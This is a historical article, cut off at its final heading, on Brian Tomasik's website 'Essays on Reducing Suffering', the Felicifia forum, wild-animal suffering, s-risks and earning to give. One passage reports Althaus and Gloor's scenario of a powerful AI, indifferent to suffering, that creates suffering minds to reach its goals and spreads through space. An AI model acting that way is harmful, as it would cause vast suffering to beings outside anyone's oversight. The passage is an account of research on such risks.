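# The History of Brian Tomasik's Website "Essays on Reducing Suffering"

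## How did the website begin, and why did its name change?

*Essays on Reducing Suffering* is a personal website where the American writer Brian Tomasik publishes essays on ethics, animal suffering and the far future. It began at utilitarian-essays.com in 2006, when Tomasik was nineteen, and moved to reducing-suffering.org in 2014. According to a short biography on a second website, Tomasik later earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009, worked as a software engineer at Microsoft for four years, and in 2013 helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on future suffering that is now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

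The early essays took their name from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the best balance of happiness over suffering for everyone affected. On the usual reading, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, and creating a new happy being counts as a gain. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. For example, Vinding's *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* starts from classical utilitarianism but ranks the interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else. Negative utilitarianism is the form of utilitarianism in which reducing suffering is the only or overriding aim.

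The site often discusses wild-animal suffering and s-risks. Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals in nature from hunger, disease, parasites, predation and early death. The main argument that there is a great deal of it is based on reproduction. Tomasik (2015) points out in *The importance of wild-animal suffering* that many species bear tens or hundreds of young at a time, and that most of these die early, often painfully. If a pair has two hundred young and the population stays level, about two of them live to breed. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything Earth has seen. The term came into use about a decade after the site began.

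### From school essays to a domain name

Most of what is known about the founding comes from Tomasik's later recollections, chiefly on the history page of Essays on Reducing Suffering. He traces his writing habit to 2003, when his 11th-grade English teacher assigned a weekly 500-word journal entry, usually on a philosophical subject. He continued after the school year ended, and in summer 2005 he compiled the entries into a long collection, sent it to a few friends, and kept adding to it. By June 2006 the collection had become a document in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Tomasik has since put that file online as a snapshot of his views at nineteen, warning that he finds some of them naive and no longer agrees with everything in it.

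He gave a matching account in 2012 to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. According to the published conversation, *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, Tomasik first heard the word "utilitarian" in spring 2005, looked it up, and was delighted to find a name for the way he already thought. He had therefore been writing essays for at least a year before he learned the term.

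Tomasik's reading in 2005 led him to wild-animal suffering, which later became the subject of much of the site. In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, he dates his concern for animals to May of that year, when he read the philosopher Peter Singer. In July, a passage in Bernard Rollin's *Animal Rights & Human Morality* raised the possibility that insects are sentient, and he spent several minutes working out how much suffering the world would then contain. He was an environmentalist at the time and assumed that preserving habitat was good for the animals living in it. He wrote an 11-page paper on how to reduce human harm to wild animals. By October he had begun to doubt that assumption. In a letter to Singer dated 17 October, which he reproduces, he asked whether insect lives might be bad on balance, since many insects live only days or weeks before a presumably painful death.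 If so, he asked, wouldn't a utilitarian have to support destroying rainforest, because this would prevent so many of those lives?

In June 2006 somebody pointed Tomasik to *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. David Pearce, who wrote it, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, according to the EA Forum's entry *David Pearce*. Tomasik wrote to Pearce with questions, and Pearce replied that his first, utilitarian response was "how can I encourage you to get a website?" After a little more discussion, Pearce reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com, and Tomasik began learning HTML and converting his LaTeX essays. Pearce and his technical helper James Evans hosted the site for free, and were still doing so when Tomasik spoke to Wiblin in 2012.

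The domain's entry in WHOIS, the public register of internet domains, supports the date. Issa Rice copies the entry in Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, and it gives a creation time of 11:34 UTC on 12 June 2006. If Tomasik is right that he first wrote to Pearce in June, the letter, the reply and the registration all happened within twelve days. The date the site opened is less certain. Rice also places the first posting in June, but bases this on Tomasik's history page, where Tomasik writes only that he then started converting the essays.

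### The change of view and the new title

Tomasik describes himself before 2006 as a very ordinary utilitarian in the manner of Singer. He thought happiness was quite important and that creating new happiness was a moral priority, even for beings who did not yet exist. During 2006 he came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. He attributes this change to Pearce's writings and to a friend who already believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering.

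The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that, by a person's values, can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. An ordinary utilitarian has a finite rate even for torture, perhaps a thousand or a million happy years for one hour. On the view Tomasik shifted to in 2006, no amount of happiness can counterbalance the worst experiences. If an act creates a billion happy lives and one life of unrelieved torture, an ordinary utilitarian will probably count it as a gain, but someone with Tomasik's later view must count it as a loss.

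His concern about wild animals did not depend on this change. The letter of October 2005 came earlier and was about whether an insect's life contains more pain than pleasure, which matters to a utilitarian at any exchange rate. He had also come across the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's article "Towards Welfare Biology" (1995), which argues that suffering predominates in nature because so many young die before maturity. Tomasik thinks Pearce's attack on the "Disneyfied" picture of nature was perhaps one of the last things that persuaded him. He spent the summer of 2006 on a mathematical analysis of whether various environmental policies increase or reduce wild-animal suffering, which he later called "overly complicated". Parts of it went into a 2007 essay, "The Predominance of Wild-Animal Suffering over Happiness: An Open Problem".

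Tomasik renamed the site "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008, on a friend's recommendation. He says he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism and wanted a title that matched his new emphasis. He also thought "utilitarianism" had a bad reputation in many circles, partly because of objections he considered naive, whereas almost everyone is in favour of reducing suffering. The new title was meant to be closer to a view that few people held, yet easier for most people to accept. It could do both because it leaves out the contested claim that happiness cannot make up for the worst suffering. The site kept its old domain name until 2014.

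Sources disagree about the website's first title. Tomasik gives it as "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism", and Rice follows him. The EA Forum entry *Brian Tomasik* gives "Utilitarian Essays". Readers used that shorter title too, as in an undated blog post, *Links on consequentialism and transhumanism*, which recommends "Utilitarian Essays by Alan Dawrst". The shorter title may just be the domain name written out as words, and Tomasik's version is the better guide to the formal title.

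Tomasik used the pen name Alan Dawrst. He was still using it in July 2009, the date beside Dawrst's name in a reference in the wiki article *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. By his 2012 interview with Wiblin, he was using his own name. No stated reason has been found for why he adopted the pen name or dropped it, and he does not mention it in his history of the site or in his essay on how he came to write about wild animals.

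### The site in October 2008

The best dated description of the early site is an interview with "Alan Dawrst" on the blog The Hoover Hog, where the first reader comment is dated 30 October 2008. In the introduction, the interviewer already puts the phrase "essays on reducing suffering" in quotation marks, which is consistent with Tomasik's date for the new title. The interviewer also presents Dawrst as an obscure thinker with some very unusual worries.

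Expected-value reasoning links those worries. It means multiplying how much is at stake by the probability that it is real, and acting on the product. Dawrst compared neglected problems to undervalued securities. Many investors look for high expected returns, so bargains in the stock market disappear quickly, but few altruists look for them in the same way, especially where the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. He therefore expected to find important problems that nobody was working on.

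Insects were his main example. He put their number at 10¹⁸, a billion billion, and his own probability that they can suffer at about 0.2, adding that he was no expert and that he knew an entomologist whose figure was close to 1. Then he let the probability fall to one in a million:

10¹⁸ insects × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹² expected sufferers

That is a trillion, more than 100 times the human population at the time, which was a little under seven billion. His own figure of 0.2 gives 2 × 10¹⁷, or roughly 30 million insects per person.

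The arithmetic is correct, but the trillion is an expected value, not a forecast. Whether insects can feel is largely a single question about insects in general, so at odds of a million to one against, the number of sufferers is almost certainly zero, with a remote chance that it is 10¹⁸. Treating that gamble as equal to a trillion certain sufferers requires neutrality about risk. Dawrst accepted this openly, remarking that businesses are sometimes risk-averse but altruists should try not to be. He compared the reasoning to that of a driver who wears a seatbelt despite being 99.98% sure of arriving safely. The calculation also doesn't estimate how much an insect feels, if anything. A reader who thinks an insect's pain is a millionth as bad as a human's would get a very different ranking.

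He applied the same method in an essay on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite loss should outweigh any finite one. The interviewer pressed him with "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens an unimaginably large harm if refused. Someone who always multiplies a harm by its probability seems bound to pay, because the threatened harm can grow faster than its probability shrinks. Most people take this as a sign that the method is flawed. Dawrst was not sure the mugging was something to avoid, and said he would accept handing over five dollars if an accurate calculation favoured it.

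He was much more careful about practical steps. He believed that wild animals outnumber those on factory farms by orders of magnitude, and that many are sick, hungry or being eaten alive. But he agreed with Singer that intervening in nature with present knowledge could easily go badly wrong, and he doubted that anyone could redesign an ecosystem. He argued for research instead. He raised the idea of paying farmers to switch to faster-acting insecticides as proof that something could be done for insects, not as a recommendation.

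Dawrst also worried about universes that do not exist yet. Some physicists have proposed that a tiny amount of matter could, in principle, inflate into a new universe, and perhaps go on to produce infinitely many. Dawrst argued that if a random universe has any chance above zero of containing sentient life, then infinitely many universes will almost surely contain infinite suffering. He conceded that they would also contain infinite happiness, but thought suffering would dominate because, as in his argument about wild animals, simple sentient creatures are more likely to evolve than intelligent ones, and most of them die young. The revised essay on laboratory universes now at Essays on Reducing Suffering includes Carl Shulman's objection that if infinitely many universes exist already, there is infinite suffering whatever anyone does, and making more may change nothing that physics can measure.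 Tomasik still has a strong intuition that adding universes matters, but allows that he could come to see the counting of universes as confused.

Minds inside computers came up only at the end, when the interviewer asked whether sadistic hobbyists might one day build simulated worlds of torment. Dawrst replied that it was not at all obvious to him that a simulation could be conscious. But he gave the idea some probability, and thought that if it were true, simulated hells "could be very real". He added that a civilisation indifferent to the experiences it creates was more likely than a cruel one.

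Much of the later idea of s-risk is already here. The forum LessWrong's reference page defines the term as future suffering that vastly exceeds all that has existed on Earth, and laboratory universes would easily meet that definition. Althaus and Gloor mention baby universes in a footnote. They also share Dawrst's thought that indifference could be enough to cause vast suffering. Their central case is a powerful AI with no concern for suffering that creates suffering minds whenever this helps it reach its goals, and spreads through space because most resources are there. But in 2008 Dawrst had no such account of how the suffering would come about. He was sceptical of the Singularity, the prospect of runaway technological change, and did not mention space colonisation. He also did not present vast suffering as a kind of catastrophe separate from human extinction that deserves its own efforts,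 as Althaus and Gloor's essay mainly uses the concept to do.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide it. He thinks people should try to make such a future more humane rather than ensure that it happens. Althaus and Gloor, who date the essay to 2013, write that Tomasik "essentially coined the term" suffering risks.

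## What was the Felicifia forum, and what did it add to the site?

Felicifia was an online forum about utilitarianism. Seth Baum started the original site, Old Felicifia, in 2006, and New Felicifia replaced it in 2008. Tomasik joined Felicifia in 2008 and became one of its most active members. Essays on Reducing Suffering had no comment section, so readers could use the forum to challenge his arguments in public and see him reply.

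### Old and New Felicifia

Baum, later a researcher on global catastrophic risks, started Felicifia as a personal blog. *Timeline of Felicifia* dates its first post to 3 September 2006, less than three months after utilitarian-essays.com was registered. Baum explained that the name came from the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. The blog soon grew into a group site at Felicifia.com, which ran on SoapBlox, a platform for community blogs. The EA Forum's *Felicifia* entry dates this change to between late 2006 and early 2007, but its references include a post by Baum called "New users start here", dated 24 September 2006. Either the group site opened within weeks of the blog, or Baum moved the post there from the blog.

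By August 2008 activity on the site had died down, and Baum opened a discussion there about its future. Sasha Cooper compared forum software in September. Cooper and Ryan Carey then set up a new forum at felicifia.org with phpBB, a free program for running message boards. The *Timeline of Felicifia* gives October as the launch month, with a question mark. The archive supports that month, since both founders' accounts date from 5 October 2008. Cooper posted as "Arepo".

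Accounts of when Old Felicifia ended range from 2007 to 2010. A user who helped recover its posts put the end at around 2007. People abandoned the site shortly after the new one opened in 2008, according to the EA Forum entry. According to an AI-generated abstract of Tomasik's *History of Old Felicifia* (2018), the site closed in 2010, when most of its visitors were spammers. These dates probably mark different stages of one decline. Baum was still using the site in August 2008, so 2007 can only be when posting slowed, and the site could easily have stayed online for spammers until 2010 after its members left in 2008. In July 2011 Carey moved the new forum's wiki to Felicifia.com, where it replaced the old forum.

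New Felicifia depended on the same two people as Tomasik's essays. In a farewell post, *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*, RyanCarey (2012) thanked James Evans for technical support and David Pearce for the servers.

The founders disagreed a little about whom the forum was for. In *Felicifia taglines*, a thread about slogans, Arepo (2008) wanted a place where people could assume utilitarianism and discuss where it leads, without defending it every time. Arepo feared that even well-meaning critics could overwhelm a small forum. Carey was keener to have opponents there, because they would force utilitarians to improve their arguments. They settled on welcoming outsiders but keeping debates about first principles out of threads on practical questions. As a result, the people who answered Tomasik there usually shared much of his ethics, and they mostly disputed his facts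 and priorities.

Tomasik's account dates from 28 October 2008, two days before the first reader comment on his Hoover Hog interview. The archive lists 1,130 posts by him, more than by Arepo (1,065) or Carey (682). His posts now appear under his real name, but other members were still calling him Alan Dawrst in early 2010, so he presumably joined under the pen name and changed it later. No post under either name has been found on Old Felicifia, but its surviving archive is incomplete, so it is unclear whether he also wrote there.

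### Careers and insects

A high-school student posting as WeAreNow asked in *Utilitarian careers?* which path in life best fits utilitarian philosophy. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) says he was the student and dates the question to January 2010. Arepo replied by recommending Dawrst's essay on earning money to donate. Tomasik (2007) had already published a version of the essay's argument in Swarthmore's student newspaper, as *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*.

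The forum added criticism. When another member recommended finance, Arepo objected that you have to multiply the value of a career by the chance that you will be interested enough to get anywhere in it. Pablo Stafforini thought finance would still be the better choice, because salaries seem to vary more between careers than people's motivation does, though he wanted data on this. Tomasik sided with Arepo. He admitted that he was "guilty" of avoiding a stressful finance job for software work he enjoyed more, and left open whether this was optimal or just selfish.

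*Lobby group for wild animal suffering?* (spindoctor, 2010) began the longest of the wild-animal discussions in March 2010. Spindoctor reported that a couple of pages by Dawrst had been enough to win a convert, and wanted a group to spread concern about wild-animal suffering because they feared that future humans might care for farm animals but still insist on leaving nature alone. Arepo thought this risk was tiny because concern for wild animals follows from utilitarianism, and also questioned how much weight insects deserve.

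Arepo pointed out that Tomasik's 2008 calculation had left out how much an insect feels. If insects feel anything, all of them together might feel less than a single vole, or each might conceivably feel as much as a person. More intense feeling is less probable, and if each doubling of the supposed intensity halves its probability, the expected suffering doesn't rise. Arepo concluded that insects were worth considering but not worth "treating as a black hole for resources".

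This is a good objection, and Tomasik's reply in April did not address it. He was more interested in spindoctor's fear about future values, which he shared, and he offered to help build a website or an organisation. In December 2012 he told friends that "our wild-animal organization" had arrived after about three years in the making. The thread ends in April 2014, when Daniel Dorado announced the website of Animal Ethics, a group whose subjects include wild-animal suffering, and Tomasik replied that it had "finally happened".

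### Arguments that moved

In *feasability of the abolition of wild animal suffering?*, a thread begun by Ruairi (2011), Tomasik was more pessimistic than Pearce about redesigning ecosystems. He thought present technology could help only large animals, whereas the problem overwhelmingly concerns small fish, insects and the like. He put more weight on discouraging people from spreading wildlife to other planets or into computer simulations. Another member, DanielLC, warned that anyone who destroys nature cannot undo it if they later learn they were wrong. Arepo added that biodiversity helps science, and that gains in knowledge compound.

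LadyMorgana then noticed that if future knowledge is valuable enough to justify keeping ecosystems despite the suffering in them, it might also justify spreading life through space, which Tomasik wanted to prevent. LadyMorgana was suspicious of this reasoning because it implied that even someone 99% sure that the world held a million times more suffering than happiness should wait for more information.

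In December 2012, discussion in the lobby-group thread returned to the distant future. Tomasik wrote that the most important aim was to stop humanity's descendants from multiplying wild-animal suffering in space and in simulations. A few hours later, a member called Hedonic Treader replied that if a powerful AI builds the future, most of the expected suffering probably won't involve anything like wild animals, and is more likely to occur in "suffering subroutines", parts of computer programs that might themselves suffer.

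Tomasik conceded much of this in a series of replies on Christmas Day. He wrote that if such subroutines can suffer, their scale could be much larger than that of simulated nature. But he doubted that programs used in industry would need to be sentient, and he noted that a single simulation of Earth's 10¹⁸ insects would be comparable to many millions of simulations of its human population. He decided to keep prioritising wild animals for the next few years because that work had momentum and he had a full-time job. He expected to be ready to work on artificial minds in five to seven years, and invited Hedonic Treader to start an organisation with him. In fact, he helped found the Foundational Research Institute the following year.

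Hedonic Treader was only partly responsible for Tomasik's shift. Tomasik also posted emails from October and November in which he and his friends had already debated the same choice. One friend, responding to Tomasik's remark that most future suffering would probably be in computer programs, had argued that these programs need not resemble wild animals in much detail. The forum made this private discussion public and let someone new to it push Tomasik further.

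The evidence is firmer for an argument about short-lived animals, which are central to Tomasik's case about suffering in nature. In March 2013 he reported that a friend doubted whether a fish swallowed on its first day suffers much. Hedonic Treader offered a biological reason: pain teaches an animal to avoid danger later, and an animal with only days to live has little use for the lesson, so evolution might have given it less pain or replaced pain with reflexes.

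Tomasik was sceptical. He thought this might be a reason to doubt that such animals are sentient at all, rather than a reason to think their pain is mild. He also saw an argument for the opposite view, since evolution may limit pain in long-lived animals so that trauma doesn't disable them for years, and a creature about to die needs no such protection.

On 1 July he announced a new essay, "Fitness Considerations for the Suffering of Short-Lived Animals", and said that Hedonic Treader's comment and talks with other people had inspired it. He summarized his view as follows: he now found it plausible that evolution makes short-lived animals more reckless, but recklessness isn't a measure of how much they feel. An animal that braves a predator to reach food would behave the same way whether it felt half as much fear as a cautious one or twice as much pleasure at the food. He did concede that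 a smaller need for learning is weak evidence against sentience. An anonymous forum member's objection had thus led to an essay on the site within about three months.

### Friendly AI

Tomasik also debated future technology with people from LessWrong. He had been sceptical of the Singularity in 2008, but in the careers thread he admitted a bias towards the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arepo, who had the opposite bias, thought that such organisations had not shown they were likely to achieve anything, whereas good charities for the poor brought a large and almost guaranteed benefit.

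A LessWrong user, probably Luke Muehlhauser of the institute, later announced an online discussion with Dawrst about utilitarianism and Friendly AI (advanced AI designed to have good effects). It took place in a forum thread, quite possibly on Felicifia. The date is also uncertain, but the announcement uses the address utilitarian-essays.com, which suggests a date before the move in 2014.

Tomasik asked why the institute paid so much attention to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He saw little chance of anyone putting it into practice unless the institute built such an AI by itself in a basement, because otherwise power politics would decide the outcome. Tomasik raises the same doubt in his essay *CEV*, though nothing shows that the exchange led to it. In an update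 for 2013–2014, he was more sympathetic to the spirit of the proposal and to compromise between value systems, but still considered the pure version unlikely.

### Who took part, and which ideas began there

Anthis lists Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, the philosophers who founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, among Felicifia's active members, along with Carl Shulman, Oscar Horta and Robert Wiblin. Anthis was a participant writing from memory a decade later, but Carey's 2012 farewell confirms other names on the list, including Stafforini and Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford). Anthis counts Felicifia as one of at least four communities that merged into effective altruism between 2008 and 2012. According to the EA Forum entry, which cites an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Bankman-Fried visited regularly in the early 2010s and credits Felicifia with introducing him to the effective altruism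 community.

Louis Francini, who built the archive of New Felicifia, has written that the forum held some of the earliest discussions of wild-animal suffering, and that its members developed and refined the idea of s-risks. Dated documents support only part of this. Tomasik's essays on wild animals came before the forum's discussions. He published on the subject in 2007 and wrote *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* in July 2009, and the lobby-group thread started from a reader's reaction to his work. The essay on short-lived animals does justify the word "refined."

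Francini has a better case on s-risks, although nobody in these threads used the term. Tomasik had already talked about laboratory universes and simulated hells in the 2008 interview. By 18 January 2010, in the thread *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, he had added terraforming (making a planet habitable) and directed panspermia (deliberately seeding a planet with life), two dangers that involve spreading life to other planets. His essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* came a year later, and the debate over suffering subroutines followed in 2012. Members of the forum worked on the idea in public, but Tomasik brought much of it with him and developed some of it by email.

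### Decline and rescue

Tomasik worried about the forum's survival well before it closed. On 27 February 2012, he pointed out in *Felicifia backups* (Tomasik, 2012) that the Internet Archive had captured the site only six times in 2011 and not at all since July. Evans replied that the database was normally backed up weekly, with a copy kept elsewhere, but advised making extra copies by hand. Carey promised to do this and, after a reminder from Tomasik in April, copied both the forum and the wiki.

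By then much of the conversation was moving to Facebook. When Carey stepped down on 14 October 2012, at the end of his medical degree, Tomasik argued that the forum was still worth paying for, because search engines did not index Facebook discussions and some were private. Arepo, who could not remember any flame wars since the forum began, agreed. Carey left the two of them as administrators. Neither knew much about running forum software, so Hurford, a student and hobbyist programmer, took over as main administrator later that month. In October 2014 he announced that Felicifia would accept no new users.

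With Evans's help, Tomasik put a copy of the older site back online in 2012, using the surviving files Baum had supplied, but technical problems soon made it inaccessible again. In 2018 he published a new archive with simpler formatting, which would be easier to maintain. On 30 May 2020, Francini announced a browsable copy of New Felicifia, which had been glitchy for years and completely inaccessible for several months. The EA Forum lists Francini's archive as complete and Tomasik's as incomplete.

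## How was the site connected with earning to give and the job at Microsoft?

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Tomasik has defended the idea on his website since 2006 and practised it at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, while writing essays in his spare time. The site's home page still lists nine essays under the heading "Making money to reduce suffering". They include a guide to employers that match large donations and a calculator for the expected value of founding a startup.

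### From pizza sales to a newspaper column

In *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, Tomasik (2006) traces his thinking to a high-school club, Youth Ending Hunger, which raised money by selling pizza. A sale brought in about $150 and took the members at least five to seven hours in total. A friend's father probably earned about $100 an hour, and Tomasik often wondered why the club didn't just ask the father for an hour and a half of his pay.

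In December 2004 Tomasik heard that a friend had left a corporation he considered "evil", and he began to think about replaceability, the idea that if you decline a job, someone else will usually do it, so your impact is only the difference between what you would do and what that person would do. In 2005 he read Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and, as he told Wiblin, an optimistic estimate that $500 of HIV prevention could save a life. Until then he had assumed that he would have to work for an activist organisation, although he loved mathematics more. He openly acknowledges that the new argument freed him from a career he did not much want.

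That autumn he researched high-earning careers, and in December 2005, six months before he had a website, he wrote "Choosing a Utilitarian Career". In 2006 he wrote a shorter piece, "Utilitarian Career Choice", which he calls "more pedantic", and published the essay on making lots of money. He has since revised that essay, and in a copy from February 2021 he dates his last nontrivial update to 8 November 2019. A column he wrote for Swarthmore's student newspaper on 20 September 2007 is a better guide to his early argument, because he reprints it with his later comments kept separate.

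### The argument in 2007

The column begins with Oxfam's budget, which covers only a limited number of policy researchers. If Oxfam hires you, it won't hire somebody else, so you make a difference only to the extent that you do the job better than that person would have.

Suppose you join a bank, a consulting company or a corporate law firm instead. After several years of frugal living, you might have $175,000 a year left after tax and expenses. If you give this to Oxfam, it can hire two or three more researchers, whose work would not have happened otherwise. In the later essay, Tomasik added a premise he had left unstated in the column: if you don't take the bank job, whoever does probably won't give the money away, since few people donate a large share of their income.

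He extended the argument to independent activists, academics and people who persuade the rich to give. He thought they might each achieve more by earning money and paying others to do the work. He allowed exceptions for unusual ability. For example, a slightly better fundraiser might bring in millions of extra dollars. But he told readers to correct for "Lake-Woebegone bias", most people's tendency to think they are above average.

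He then put numbers on the choice. The Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that treats eye disease, claimed that $25 could prevent one case of blindness. Tomasik compared two people who work for 45 years and give away everything left after tax and living costs:

High-paying career: $200,000 × 45 = $9 million, and $9 million ÷ $25 = 360,000 cases

Nonprofit career: $30,000 × 45 = $1.35 million, and $1.35 million ÷ $25 = 54,000 cases

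The second line counts only the nonprofit worker's donations, not the value of the work itself. Tomasik presented such figures as a minimum that any other career plan would have to beat. The two people's donations differ by $170,000 a year, so on these assumptions the nonprofit career is better only if the worker does at least $170,000 more good each year than the person who would otherwise have had the job. An outstanding fundraiser might manage that, but most junior staff would not.

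Tomasik admitted ignoring inflation and investment returns. He defended the simple division by arguing that there are many good causes, so an extra dollar to charity does about as much good as the one before. He inferred that donors who invest before giving should usually choose riskier shares with higher expected returns, an early form of the risk neutrality he defended in his 2008 interview.

In March 2014 he added that he now found the $25 figure "too cheap to be believable", and noted that the charity evaluator GiveWell had not made the foundation one of its top charities. A higher cost per case would lower both totals by the same proportion. At $1,000 per case, they fall to 9,000 and 1,350, and the high earner still prevents nearly seven times as many.

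His more serious doubt was whether jobs are as replaceable as he had suggested. If they are not, the work the sum leaves out could be worth a great deal. He still thought people considering low-level nonprofit jobs should probably earn to give instead if they could make a lot of money in a harmless industry.

### How replaceable are workers and donations?

The current essay gives a more careful account of what happens when a charity hires someone. Suppose that charities have fixed budgets and all rank applicants in the same order. If you take a job, the runner-up takes a job at another charity from somebody weaker, and so on until the weakest person who would have been hired drops out. Your impact is then the gap between you and that person, which may be much larger than the gap between you and the runner-up. Tomasik thinks the true impact is probably lower, because the person who drops out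 won't always be the weakest and because a talented applicant may cost more.

An extra applicant also pushes wages down a little, so charities can hire slightly more people in total. The effect is probably small for jobs that almost anyone could do, because workers go elsewhere as soon as pay falls. For other jobs, one more applicant might raise the total hired by an appreciable fraction of a worker.

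Tomasik also applies replaceability to donors. In 2007 he had assumed that paying the salaries of two or three researchers would buy two or three researchers' worth of new work. The essay gives a counterexample. Organisation X hires an analyst, Bob, for $40,000. Bob produces 1.3 units of value at X, but would otherwise have produced 1.0 at another good organisation, Y. Y fills its vacancy with Chris, who produces 0.6 and would not otherwise have done charitable work.

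Without your $40,000: Bob at Y (1.0) + Chris elsewhere (0) = 1.0

With your $40,000: Bob at X (1.3) + Chris at Y (0.6) = 1.9

Your money has added 0.9, although you see Bob produce 1.3. Only 0.3 of the 0.9 comes from Bob's move. The other 0.6 comes from Chris, who works for an organisation you did not fund. Tomasik made up the numbers and says the result depends heavily on them. If Chris had also come from a good charity, you would have to follow the chain to the next vacancy.

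A committed employee can cost far more than their salary. Tomasik imagines that the animal activist Nick Cooney accepts $25,000 from a charity when he could have taken a corporate job and donated $75,000. The full cost of hiring him is then $100,000. A donor who divides a gift by the average nonprofit salary will therefore overestimate how much extra work it buys, especially if the charity hires people who would otherwise have been generous donors.

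### Four years at Microsoft

Tomasik explored several careers while at college. His résumé lists two actuarial exams, passed in 2006–07, and an internship as an actuarial analyst in summer 2007, just before the column appeared. He chose software partly because starting salaries were high, often higher than in finance or consulting, because he would not need another degree, and because it could lead to a startup. Starting pay mattered because he thought he might earn for only a few years and then "retire" to write. He wrote in WeAreNow's careers thread that stress also put him off finance.

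From 2009, Tomasik worked on the team that ranked the main results on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. He built three of its ranking algorithms, which handled more than 5 billion searches a month on Bing and Yahoo. He enjoyed the work and found that arguing about philosophy with colleagues strengthened friendships.

Microsoft matched employees' donations to tax-deductible charities up to $12,000 a year. Tomasik told Wiblin in 2012 that he used the full allowance every year, so at least $24,000 a year reached charities. He gave to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, which both promote vegetarianism. He conservatively estimated that each dollar The Humane League spent on advertisements prevented about 120 days of suffering on factory farms and the deaths of 20 fish. He thought the larger benefit was that people who care about farm animals might come to care about wild ones.

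He put some of his remaining spare income into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the charity later. He used the rest to buy shares, in case he later wanted to fund projects that did not qualify as charities.

There appears to be no published total for Tomasik's donations during the Microsoft years alone. His résumé puts his donations since 2009 at about $200,000, but does not give an end date or say whether this includes Microsoft's contributions. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018) lists $74,010 in donations from him, made up of $36,000 to Vegan Outreach, $26,010 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $12,000 to Animal Charity Evaluators. The list is incomplete, since it has no gift from Tomasik to The Humane League. Timelines lists Tomasik and Patrick Brinich-Langlois as the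 joint top donors to Effective Animal Activism, the forerunner of Animal Charity Evaluators, for 2012–2013.

### Who thought of it first?

The EA Forum entry on Tomasik calls his 2006 essay "the first explicit articulation" of the argument for earning to give. Its only reference for this is Jeff Kaufman's blog post *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). Kaufman, then a software engineer at Google who was himself earning to give, wrote that the essay was the oldest version of the argument he could find. He asked readers for earlier ones, and they sent him some.

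A reader pointed to the philosopher Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). Unger argued that it is seriously wrong for many academics, such as a law professor who could join a top corporate firm, not to take a much better-paid job and give most of the money away. This is clearly earning to give, but Unger compares a lucrative job with an academic one and does not ask whether a charity worker would be replaced. His main subject is how much we must sacrifice for others.

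Jack Norris, who co-founded Vegan Outreach, came closer to the idea of earning to give in 2004, when he wrote that somebody whose job does not directly promote animal rights can do much for animals by funding the movement. Tomasik read this passage around summer 2005 and later donated to Norris's organisation. Kaufman reports that Tomasik said he got the idea partly from Norris, but in the essay Tomasik writes that he came up with the argument on his own and that Norris reinforced his view of money. Both accounts could be true if Norris contributed the point about money and Tomasik the point about jobs.

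The idea of earning more to give more is much older. In the 18th century John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached that people should gain, save and give all they could. Kaufman (2013) recounts in *History of Earning to Give III* that Wesley lived on £28 a year from 1731 until he died in 1791, while his income rose from £30 to £1,400. At the peak he gave away 98% of it. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* gives another example, Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

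*History of Earning to Give II* (Kaufman, 2013) reproduces a letter that a recent graduate sent to Singer around 1998. The graduate was volunteering for Food First, an anti-hunger group, and asked whether to take a six-figure job at Chase Manhattan instead, since a small part of the salary could pay somebody else to do the same work. Singer answered yes, for anyone "strong enough" not to become like their colleagues. The letter makes almost the same argument as Tomasik's Oxfam example, but it leaves out replaceability. The graduate saw that a donation could pay for a substitute, but not that a charity with a vacancy would have found one anyway. Kaufman says the earliest discussion of this point he could find is in Tomasik's essay.

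Kaufman read the essay years after its publication, so the 2006 version may not have contained every part of the argument. The column shows that Tomasik had the full argument by September 2007. He was not the first to recommend earning to give, but he may well have been the first to base a full public argument for it on replaceability. His résumé says only that he was "one of the first" to describe the argument in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. In the essay, he adds that at least three friends had already taken the same path for similar reasons.

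Tomasik has a clearer claim to the name "earning to give". When 80,000 Hours began promoting the idea in 2011, it used the term "professional philanthropy". Kaufman thought the term was misleading and asked for alternatives in August 2012. On a mailing list, Tomasik suggested "Earning to Give" or "Earning to Donate", and Kaufman thought the first was obviously the right choice. Niel Bowerman had independently proposed "earn to donate".

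### Leaving Microsoft

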